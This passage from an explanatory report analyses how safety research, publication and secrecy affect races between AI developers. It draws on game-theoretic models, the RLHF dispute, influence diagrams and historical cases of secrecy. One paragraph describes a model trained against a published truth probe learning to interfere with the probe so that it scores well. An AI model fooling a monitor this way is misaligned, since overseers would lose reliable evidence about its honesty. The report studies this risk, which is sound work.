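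Risk compensation can also be partial. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that can adjust their speed gradually. In an illustrative case, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

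### Technologies that are almost safe enough to use

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) studies when risk compensation outweighs the gain. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each state's knowledge has three levels and rises by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the second level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning but also the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. The technology is completely safe at the third level, so a state that waits may win without risk, but it may also lose to a rival that deploys first.

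In one example, the leader is at the second level, the laggard is at the first, and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states wait, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Solving the model with the example's other settings gives these overall chances of disaster:

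| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Overall risk if enmity is 0.3 | Overall risk if enmity is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is 0.3, a shared safety method that lowers the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% raises the overall risk from 4% to 17%. Even lowering that version's risk to 6% leaves the states worse off than before. When enmity is 0.6, the same improvements always help, because the states were already willing to deploy that version. Safety methods are therefore most likely to backfire between rivals who are only moderately hostile, because they were more cautious to begin with.

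Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from using them, partly for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in reliability could persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough, even though substantial risks remain. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results greatly reduce the risk. Alternatively, researchers could make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the dangerous one.

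The size of the jump in the table depends on two assumptions that Stafford and colleagues make. The first is that states choose among only a few versions of the technology, so a small change in risk can produce a large change in behaviour. The second is that states settle on the safest equilibrium available. If rivals trust each other too little to do that, they may already be deploying the most powerful version, and a safety method would reduce the risk.

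### Which rival should receive the method

In the race models described earlier, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also analyse races in which the loser's precautions matter, as they would if a trailing laboratory ran dangerous tests of its own. The chance of avoiding disaster is then a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels, with weights *γ* and 1 − *γ*. If neither state knows anyone's capability and luck plays no part, their equations give a safety level of

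$$s=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\mu\,[\gamma+(1-\gamma)(1-e)]}{2e}\right)$$

With *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the risk of disaster is 20% if only the winner's precautions count and 56% if both states' precautions count equally. In the second case, each state takes less care because half the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival if the rival wins.

When states know their own capabilities, a weak state also takes more care than it otherwise would, because its precautions matter even if it loses. The most reckless states are then moderately strong ones, which are also more likely to win. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore advise policymakers in such races to pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

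The leader's access to a safety method can matter most, even when only the winner can cause a disaster. In the earlier race between teams with capabilities of 1.9 and 1.7 and an enmity of 1, the leader can give up only 0.2 of its speed for precautions, so the risk is 80%. If a new method halves the speed lost for any given level of safety, the leader can reach a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken. The risk then falls to 60%, whether or not the other team also has the method. If only the trailing team has it, the risk stays at 80%.

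There is no harmful risk compensation in this example because the leader was already taking as much risk as it needed to stay ahead. If its lead had been large enough for full precautions, it could have used the saving to go faster without becoming less safe.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also made AI products better. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that those people would rate highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping to build more ambitious alignment methods on it. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success prompted Google to declare a "code red". Critics concluded that safety research had sped up the AI race.

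Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to get basic methods working before they can study harder problems, and that several more ambitious proposals rely on the same techniques. One is debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer to help a person judge it. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. In his view, avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more sudden change when they noticed. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

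One critic replied that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that most of its success was due to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano attributed the success to the free and convenient chat interface, and to the public not having noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training on good written dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF.

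The evidence on this point was weak. Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on examples and a later one trained with RLHF, which showed a real but modest improvement. Another reader pointed out that the two models might also have learned from different data. The critic's best example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he considered too badly behaved to succeed commercially. He believed Microsoft had built it without RLHF, but he was relying on another reader's guess.

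The two came closer on the size of the effect, though both were guessing and neither described a change of years. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano answered that he could probably accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2% to 5%, and that this might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at all at one to four weeks. The critic still thought the harm was greater, because the new money would go more directly into building advanced AI than most investment did.

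Another reader objected that Christiano's work had achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner. But that reasoning applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If others would have done the work anyway, both are smaller, but this doesn't show which is larger.

The critic also remarked that the worst problem with earlier chatbots was that they tended to make controversial statements. If RLHF solved this, companies could release models they would otherwise have kept back, a form of risk compensation. Christiano himself accepts that RLHF can leave behaviour that only looks good. A method that fixes embarrassing failures but not the most dangerous ones could easily raise total risk, because companies would have less reason for caution while most of the danger would remain.

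### Keeping safety research private

Some safety researchers responded to this problem by publishing less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the institute would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

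MIRI was trying to replace confused ideas about advanced AI with clearer ones, and feared that these would also help people build it. It also wanted its researchers to follow their ideas without first asking whether each one was safe to share. A reader commenting on *On MIRI's new research directions* found the nondisclosure policy sensible for a simpler reason, that it would help the staff focus.

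Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's nondisclosure policy was useful if only because it would show others what happens when an organisation takes such a step. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall. MIRI's leaders later came to see their alignment research as a failure, and readers' responses to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* discuss the organisation's move from technical research to policy and public outreach. The policy has shown others little, because outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished results would have helped anyone build more capable systems, or whether outside criticism would have improved the research or ended it sooner.

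Publishing interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, attracts newcomers and criticism and lets every developer look for hidden problems in its own models. But understanding how models work can also help developers improve them. The design of H3, a language-model architecture from 2022, drew on interpretability research into how models recall earlier text.

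Publishing an interpretability method can also make it less reliable. A reader commenting on Christiano's essay imagines a developer training a model to satisfy a truth probe, a tool meant to detect from the model's internal activity whether the model is being truthful. The model's scores would improve, but partly because it learned to interfere with the probe. A developer in a hurry could do this with a published probe and mistake the good scores for evidence of safety. Keeping the probe private would prevent that, but would also stop careful rivals from using it.

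### When sharing capability results tightens a race

Sharing capability results helps rivals catch up. In a 2017 article on openness in AI development, Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly beneficial. He was more worried that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could leave competitors so close together when advanced AI arrives that a developer could not win the race while using any safety method that slowed it down.

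Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the concern that publishing capability results can raise the risk of disaster by helping rivals catch up. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, shrinking the leader's lead from 0.6 to 0.2 raises that risk from 40% to 80%.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes an exception in which closing the gap between rivals lowers the overall risk. A laggard that badly wants to win, and has a reasonable chance of doing so with its less advanced technology, will deploy that technology before it understands the risks. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. It can also wait, because it has a fair chance of being the first to reach a technology that is both safe and effective. However, if enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the paper finds that the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches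 up, so helping it would increase the danger.

A leader could also offer its results in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, since each side loses something if it ends. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

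### When complete openness removes the reason to race

Gan finds that openness about capabilities can slow a race if every laboratory publishes all its findings immediately. In the model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Faster research brings advanced AI sooner but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys every laboratory's prospects, and a laboratory that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize.

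Gan measures the pressure to race by how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. For *N* competing laboratories, this is

$$\underbrace{Nr}_{\text{discounting and shared hazard}}+\underbrace{\kappa(N-1)\pi}_{\text{contest}}$$

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, an *r* of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and a *π* of 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month. If the laboratories could choose one speed together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

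Publishing every discovery immediately closes this gap in two steps. First, it ends the contest, which removes the 7.5% that comes from it, because all the laboratories reach advanced AI at the same moment and have equal chances of winning the prize.

Second, each laboratory now takes full account of the hazard its research adds. If the three laboratories keep their findings private, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but raises only its own third of the industry's hazard, because the other two don't speed up with it. If they share everything, the same effort adds just as much hazard but speeds up everyone's progress by only a third as much. The ratio of benefit to hazard is then the same for one laboratory as for the whole group, so each prefers the speed the group would choose. This lowers the required reduction from 0.75% to 0.25%.

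Gan's main numerical example covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest ends, but findings stay private | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All findings are public at once, or the laboratories choose one speed together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

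These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, coordination lowers it to about 4%. The coordinated speed is the best one for the laboratories, which ignore both the benefits to their customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

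Gan's result and Bostrom's concern are compatible because they apply to different degrees of openness. Partial publication can leave the leader with a lead that is too small to allow time for precautions but still worth defending. Complete and immediate publication prevents anyone from having a lead. Moving from secrecy towards openness could therefore make a race more dangerous before it makes it safer.

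Real releases fall short of Gan's ideal. A laboratory that publishes late keeps its lead until then. With Gan's figures, a six-month lead multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by about 1.6, so laboratories would still compete to some extent. Each laboratory would also have a reason to keep its best research private while publishing the rest, since a secret finding would put it ahead of everyone else. Publication would therefore have to be enforced, and it is much harder to prove that a laboratory has published everything than to check what it has published.

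Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, which could use the published findings without publishing their own. The domestic laboratories would then be helping a rival that could still get ahead of them. The catastrophe in the model is also limited to loss of control over AI, so the 6% excludes harm by attackers who deliberately misuse what the laboratories publish.

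## Calculating what a finding is worth when rivals will react

A laboratory that makes a new finding has to decide what to do with it before knowing how rivals will respond. It can use an influence diagram to compare its options. This is a drawing of a decision, together with the numbers needed to solve it. Ovals are chance nodes, for things the decision maker does not control, such as whether an accident happens. Rectangles are decision nodes, for her choices, and diamonds are value nodes, for the payoffs. An arrow into a chance or value node means that its probabilities or payoffs depend on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node means that she knows the outcome of the node where the arrow starts before she chooses.

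Learning something adds an arrow to the diagram. To find out what a safety test is worth to a lone developer, an analyst draws an arrow from "model is safe" to "release or delay", solves the diagram with and without it, and subtracts. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) analyses such diagrams for one decision maker, who never loses by receiving perfect information. That guarantee does not cover an arrow into someone else's decision. In a numerical example in *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), an uninformed agent picks the option that the informer prefers. Giving the agent full information changes that choice and reduces the informer's payoff from 0.71 to 0.

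### A calculation that leaves out the rivals

The following case and its numbers are invented. A laboratory discovers a safer way to train its models. Using the method in its own training would cut the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points. If it publishes the method, its rivals will use it too and cut the risk by another 1.5 points. But publication may persuade the rivals to speed up, which would add 5 points. The values below are in points of risk avoided, so they measure the benefit to the public and exclude the laboratory's profits.

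An analyst who held everything about the rivals fixed would count only the direct effect, which is 2 points whether or not the laboratory publishes. In practice she would probably add the 1.5 points from the rivals, since those points are the reason to publish, but assume that the rivals continue at their present speed. Publication is then worth 3.5 points and private use 2, but this calculation omits the harmful part of the rivals' response.

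Risk analysts have made this kind of mistake before. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of bioterrorism risk. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* reports that a National Research Council committee found several shortcomings in it, including a failure to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. A terrorist who hears about a new vaccine may choose a different disease. A model that gives each type of attack a fixed probability leaves out this reaction, so a new vaccine always lowers the total risk it calculates.

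Some current models of AI risk are Bayesian networks, which resemble influence diagrams with only chance nodes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds one for each of its attack scenarios. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out, these networks can show how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones, and analysts can update them as evidence arrives. They include rivals' behaviour only if the analyst adds a node for it and connects that node to what the laboratory discloses. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) leaves network models that could represent feedback loops to future work.

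### Treating the response as a probability

The simplest repair is to add a chance node for whether the rivals speed up, with an arrow from the decision to publish. Suppose that publication sets off the speed-up with probability 0.6. Private use avoids this unless word gets out, which has a 30% chance. A leak sets off the speed-up with the same probability as publication, but does not reveal enough for rivals to use the method. The values are now

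$$\text{publish}=2+1.5-0.6\times5=0.5,\qquad \text{use privately}=2-0.3\times0.6\times5=1.1$$

Private use is now the better choice, but that depends on the guess of 0.6:

| Chance that the news sets off a speed-up | Publish | Use privately |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 43% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 80% | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100% | −1.5 | 0.5 |

If *q* is the chance of a speed-up, publication is worth 3.5 − 5*q* and private use is worth 2 − 1.5*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 3/7, or about 43%. Near that point, a small error in estimating *q* can reverse the ranking, but the loss is small. At 50%, for example, a laboratory that published would lose only a quarter of a point compared with using the finding privately.

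The better choice also depends on the chance of a leak. With *q* at 0.6, publication becomes better again if a leak is more likely than not, because the laboratory would then probably face the speed-up without the benefit of rivals using the method. If a leak did give rivals the method, private use would be worth 1.55 and the tie would fall to 30%. The chance of a leak would not change that tie, because a leak would have the same effects as publication.

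Adversarial risk analysis is a way to derive a figure such as 0.6. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how an analyst takes one party's side and treats the rival's aims and beliefs as uncertain. The analyst draws possible aims and beliefs at random, works out the rival's best choice for each draw, and counts how often the rival chooses each action.

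Suppose that speeding up would cost the rival $1 billion, and that the analyst thinks its competitive gain would be worth between zero and $2.5 billion, with all values equally likely. The gain has a 60% chance of exceeding the cost, so *q* is 0.6. If she thought the cost was $1.5 billion, *q* would be 0.4, and she would recommend publication.

She may also be unsure how the rival makes decisions. Banks and colleagues let an analyst assign probabilities to several possibilities, such as that the rival looks for an equilibrium or that it does not think strategically. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the rival will follow its existing plan whatever it hears, and keeps the figure of 0.6 for the other cases, *q* falls to 0.4 and publication is again the better choice.

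This approach is harder to apply when the rival's choice depends on what it expects the laboratory to do. The analyst then has to estimate what the rival believes about her, including what it thinks she believes about it. Banks and colleagues suggest that she stop adding levels of belief when she has no more information to use, and cite studies in which people rarely reason more than two levels deep outside highly structured games such as chess. They acknowledge that every version of the method takes significant effort. The result is also one party's opinion, so if two laboratories analyse each other this way, each may plan for a response that the other does not intend to make.

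### Giving rivals their own decisions

The alternative is to give rivals their own decision and value nodes and solve for an equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal version 2003) extended influence diagrams this way.

In one of their examples, Alice is thinking of building a patio and considers secretly poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree, which would block the view. Bob can see whether the tree is sick and call a tree doctor, and Alice will know whether the doctor has come before she decides on the patio. Bob can make his decision from the tree's health alone. Alice has to predict what Bob will do before she can decide about the poison, so his decision is "strategically relevant" to hers. An analyst therefore solves Bob's decision first, then the patio, then the poison. If a laboratory publishes everything its rivals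 need to know, the analyst can likewise work out the rivals' reaction first and then the laboratory's best choice.

Silence is harder to analyse because what it tells a rival depends on what the laboratory would have published. Koller and Milch describe a similar problem in a card game where one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. To know what the bet reveals about the card, the second player has to know when the first would bet. An analyst must therefore solve the laboratory's decision and the rival's together. The calculation above assumed that silence causes no reaction. If silence without a leak had more than a 17% chance of setting off the speed-up, publication would be better than private use.

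If the analyst knows the rival's payoffs exactly, the rival's response in such a diagram is usually certain. To represent doubt about those payoffs, she adds a chance node for them, with an arrow to the rival's decision but none to the laboratory's. Banks and colleagues show that this method gives the same answer as adversarial risk analysis when the rival acts after seeing the laboratory's choice. The answers can differ when both act at once.

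*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a distinction between changes that players learn about before choosing how to behave and changes that they do not. In its example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm can see only whether the worker went to university. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, but a hard-working person loses 1 by going to university and a lazy person loses 2. In one equilibrium, the firm hires only graduates and everyone goes to university.

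Suppose a lottery now sends only half of the workers to university. If the firm does not know about the lottery, it keeps rejecting everyone without a degree, and a worker's expected payoff is 1.75. If the firm does know, it has no reason to prefer graduates and does best to hire everyone, which raises the worker's expected payoff to 4.25. Like the lottery the firm does not know about, a finding that a laboratory uses in secret has only a direct effect until it leaks. Publication lets rivals take the finding into account when they choose how to act.

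Both methods require the analyst to know every party's payoffs, and Hammond and colleagues also assume that all the parties agree on the probabilities in the game. Laboratories that disagree about how dangerous their systems are violate this assumption. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) develops diagrams for agents who hold different beliefs about the game and about one another. Foxabbott and colleagues warn that the usual kinds of equilibrium are often unrealistic in that setting, and propose a method in which each agent responds to its model of how the others reason.

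A diagram can also have several equilibria, so it may give several values for a finding instead of one. In *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024), two agents each decide whether to repair one component of a shared system, and an inspection can have negative value for one of them in some equilibria. Its value is never negative for either agent if they reach the best equilibrium both with and without the inspection. An analyst who assumes that laboratories will coordinate well may therefore rule out the harm she is trying to measure.

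Computing an equilibrium is often easier than finding the right numbers. Koller and Milch took about an hour and 21 minutes to solve a game in which 34 landowners decide what to build along a road, although a full game tree would have had 3⁶⁸ end points. But their method finds only one equilibrium, and their diagrams can become unnecessarily large when the possible events depend on earlier choices. Disclosure is such a case, because a finding can leak only if the laboratory has not already published it. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes open-source software for solving these diagrams.

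### Whether to do the research at all

The laboratory must decide whether to investigate before it has anything to publish. Banks and colleagues diagram the case of private information with an arrow from the information to the defender's decision but not to the attacker's. An analyst can extend the diagram with an earlier decision node for whether to look for the information.

Suppose the research has a 50% chance of producing the method. If no rival notices the research, it is worth half of 1.1, or 0.55 points, before subtracting its costs. A model that kept the rivals' speed fixed would have given 1.75 points.

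Rivals may also notice the research itself, for instance through the people the laboratory hires. If this sets off the speed-up, the risk rises by 5 points whether or not the research succeeds, and publishing adds no further risk. With an even chance of a method worth 3.5 points, the value of the research is then −5 + 1.75 = −3.25. If the rivals do not react to the research, its value is still 0.55. The research therefore lowers the expected risk only if the chance that it provokes the rivals is below about 14%.

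Secret research can also have negative value. If the chance of a speed-up is 90% and the chance of a leak is 60%, publishing the method is worth −1 and using it privately is worth −0.7. The laboratory could delete its records, but its staff would still remember the method and could talk about it. The laboratory would do better not to start the research, even if it were free.

Leaks are often deliberate, so assigning them a fixed probability can be misleading too. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to insiders, because conventional risk analysis cannot represent how an intelligent opponent thinks. A laboratory's risk of a leak may depend on how closely it watches its staff and whether they think the secrecy is justified.

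### Estimating the chance of a response

Past behaviour is the most direct evidence. Banks and colleagues describe a standard formula for combining it with prior opinion:

$$\text{estimated chance of a speed-up}=\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

Here *x* is the number of times rivals sped up after *n* similar announcements. The analyst chooses *a* and *b* to reflect her opinion beforehand, as if she had already seen *a* speed-ups and *b* cases without one. If both are 1 and rivals sped up after two of four announcements, the estimate is 50%, and the laboratory in the invented case should keep its method private. If they sped up after only one, the estimate is 33%, and it should publish.

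One misjudged episode could therefore reverse the decision. For example, an analyst might count OpenAI's release of o3-mini as a response to R1, even though OpenAI had planned it before R1 appeared. She may also have few cases in which both the news and the state of the race were similar. Experiments such as the race game played in pairs provide more cases, but with much smaller stakes.

When there is little history, experts can estimate the chance of a response directly or estimate the parts of the rival's decision and let the analyst calculate the chance from them. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) sets out both approaches. Estimating the parts shows where experts disagree. Two experts who both put the chance of a response at 50% may have very different views of what a speed-up would cost the rival, and the laboratory may be able to check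 that cost.

In the invented case, suppose the laboratory could find out in advance whether its rivals would speed up. It would publish if they would not, for a value of 3.5, and use the method privately if they would, for a value of 0.5. With a 60% chance of a speed-up, this averages 1.7. Without the knowledge, the laboratory's best option is private use, which averages 1.1, so knowing would add 0.6, or more than half. But the laboratory cannot simply ask its rivals how they would react to the method, because asking would reveal that the method exists.

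## Choosing between withholding, restricted sharing and publication

A laboratory with a new finding can keep it secret, share it with a government institute or another company's safety staff, publish it after a few months, or publish it at once. These options differ in who can act on the finding and how it might leak.

### Six routes for a finding

| Route | Who can act on the finding | Who may react badly | How it leaks |
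|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it internal | The developer's own staff | Rivals who notice the secrecy | Staff change jobs, or spies get in |
| Tell a government institute or an evaluator | Officials and testers, who can check it and warn those at risk | Agencies that want the capability for themselves | Officials talk, or evaluators also work for rivals |
| Tell rival safety teams | Companies whose models have the same flaw | Those companies' managers and capability researchers | Recipients pass it on to colleagues |
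| Publish a summary | Anyone who can prepare without the details | Rivals who learn what is possible | Skilled readers work out the rest |
| Publish in full | Everyone | Attackers and rivals | Nothing is left to leak |
| Publish after a delay | Chosen recipients first, then everyone | The same people as for full publication, but later | Rumours spread, or someone else publishes first |

A government institute can act for the public without competing for customers. But in a race between states, its government is a competitor too. When that government receives a report that a model can break into well-defended networks, it learns of a possible weapon as well as a danger.

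A rival's safety team works for the same managers who decide how fast the company moves, so information shared with the team may reach them. The risk is small if the information concerns a flaw and larger if it shows how capable a model is. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already released. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers this a possible shortcoming because the tests could not catch problems before release. An advantage of the limit was that neither company learned how advanced the other's unreleased models were.

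Laboratories may also use private channels to share research they would otherwise keep internal. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, suggests that legal and communications staff would more readily approve sending alarming research to other laboratories than publishing it, because private sharing carries less risk of bad publicity.

Summaries work best when people can prepare for a danger without knowing how to cause it, but a skilled rival can learn even from a summary that a goal is achievable.

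### Two weeks of partial secrecy

Anthropic combined several of these routes in November 2026, after its unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack lattice-based cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 16 November it sent the results to several outside cryptographers, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the US government also received drafts. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November.

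Some of the news spread before then. Researchers heard about the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming, but that it would not endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's new website, which set off more speculation. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports experts' complaints that the lack of information caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

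The finding posed no practical threat. The review group estimated that breaking even the weakest versions of the current standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best known attacks need. It expected others to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improved versions would ever threaten real systems.

The delay gave outsiders time to check the results, so readers had an independent judgment as well as the company's own on the day of publication. It also caused a few days of needless alarm. A delay might have done more harm if the finding had been more dangerous, because skilled attackers would have learned where to look from rumours of a weakness in lattice methods before defenders had any details.

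### What silence reveals

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 why people often make pessimistic guesses when information is withheld without explanation. Suppose each developer's safety test score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and developers can prove their scores at no cost. If no developer published, customers would assume a score of 50, so every developer with a higher score would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume that the silent developers averaged 25, and those with scores above 25 would publish too. This would continue until customers assumed that any silent developer had scored 0.

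Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, pointed out in 1985 that the argument is weaker if customers don't know whether a developer has a score to publish. If there is a 50% chance that a developer ran the test, developers with scores below about 41 don't publish them, and customers treat silence as equivalent to a score of 41. If the chance is 90%, the cut-off falls to 24. A law that required every developer to run the test, but let each decide whether to publish, would therefore lead most developers to publish their results.

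Developers may be unable or unwilling to prove good news about their models. A company may be confident that its model is honest but have no test that would convince a rival, or the proof might require revealing a valuable training method. Silence is then a weaker sign of bad news, because safe and unsafe developers both have reasons to stay silent.

In a race, withholding results can reveal what a laboratory meant to hide. If it publishes its cyberattack results for every model except the newest, rivals can infer that the newest one probably did something remarkable. The laboratory could avoid this by deciding before each test which kinds of result to withhold, and withholding them even when they are unremarkable. But that policy hides more than safety requires and deprives defenders of harmless results they could have used.

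Publishing failures also helps. The review group asked AI laboratories to report which encryption systems they had tried to break, which had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. If laboratories did this routinely, people would have less need to guess what a gap in the record meant. The reports would also be useful because a system that has survived a serious attack deserves more trust. The group considered Anthropic's failure to improve attacks on one kind of lattice encryption meaningful evidence that that kind is secure.

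### When any holder can publish alone

A laboratory that decides to keep a finding private may not be the only one that has it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show how errors accumulate when each member of a group can act alone. Suppose five laboratories have made the same discovery, which would be better kept private, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

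$$1-0.9^5\approx 41\%$$

If publication required three of the five laboratories to agree, the chance of a wrong publication would fall below 1%. Requiring all five to agree would lower it further, but would also make it easier to block a finding that ought to be public. If each laboratory had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to such a finding, there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked it.

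The 41% is an upper estimate for laboratories that think alike and so tend to make the same mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong publication would be 10%.

A laboratory should also consider what other laboratories' restraint implies. Suppose publication is initially as likely to be right as wrong, and each laboratory judges correctly nine times in ten. A laboratory that favours publication then has a 90% chance of being right. If it learns that four others have the same finding and that each independently judged against publication, that chance drops to 1 in 730. It will rarely know this much, because a rival that has published nothing may not have made the discovery. But if it can find out which other laboratories have the finding, it has good reason to ask them before acting alone.

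### Secrecy before the atomic bomb

Physicists faced this problem in 1939. German chemists had just reported that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one first. On 2 February he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, suggesting that scientists might keep results about these neutrons out of the journals. Spencer Weart describes Szilard's campaign in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

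Joliot-Curie's group published evidence in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues had similar results but had arranged to delay publication. At the end of the month, Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf telegraphed the Paris group with a plan for physicists to withhold such papers. Joliot-Curie replied that the plan was reasonable but came too late, since news of related American work had already reached the press. The physicists in America then let their own papers appear.

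On 22 April the French group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, more than enough for a chain reaction and well above the true figure of about 2.5. Two days later, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, two chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a new explosive. The French papers may have encouraged them, but Germans had discovered fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves. Secrecy in Paris and New York would probably only have delayed German interest.

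Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many, and measurements at Columbia University showed that very pure graphite would work. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to keep the result private. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce and came from Norway.

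The historian Mark Walker considers the withheld measurement less important than do some accounts, which treat it as one of the most valuable secrets of the war. He points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the problem of impurities, and that army officials thought graphite of the necessary purity would be too expensive. The American figure might have changed the officials' minds, but Germany would still have needed factories to build a bomb, and German officials decided in 1942 not to give the project the priority that would have required.

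By 1942, American journals were already holding back papers on fission under a voluntary scheme. The scheme made it hard for a physicist who disagreed to publish alone, which largely solved the problem that had defeated Szilard in 1939. But readers could notice that papers were missing. Early that year, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for reactions to his own research and found that the leading specialists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. His letter may not have made much difference, because Soviet leaders also had reports from spies in Britain.

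The scheme worked as well as it did because physicists depended on a few journals and because their countries were at war or preparing for it, whereas AI companies can publish on their own websites and their staff often move to rivals.

### Whose interest secrecy serves

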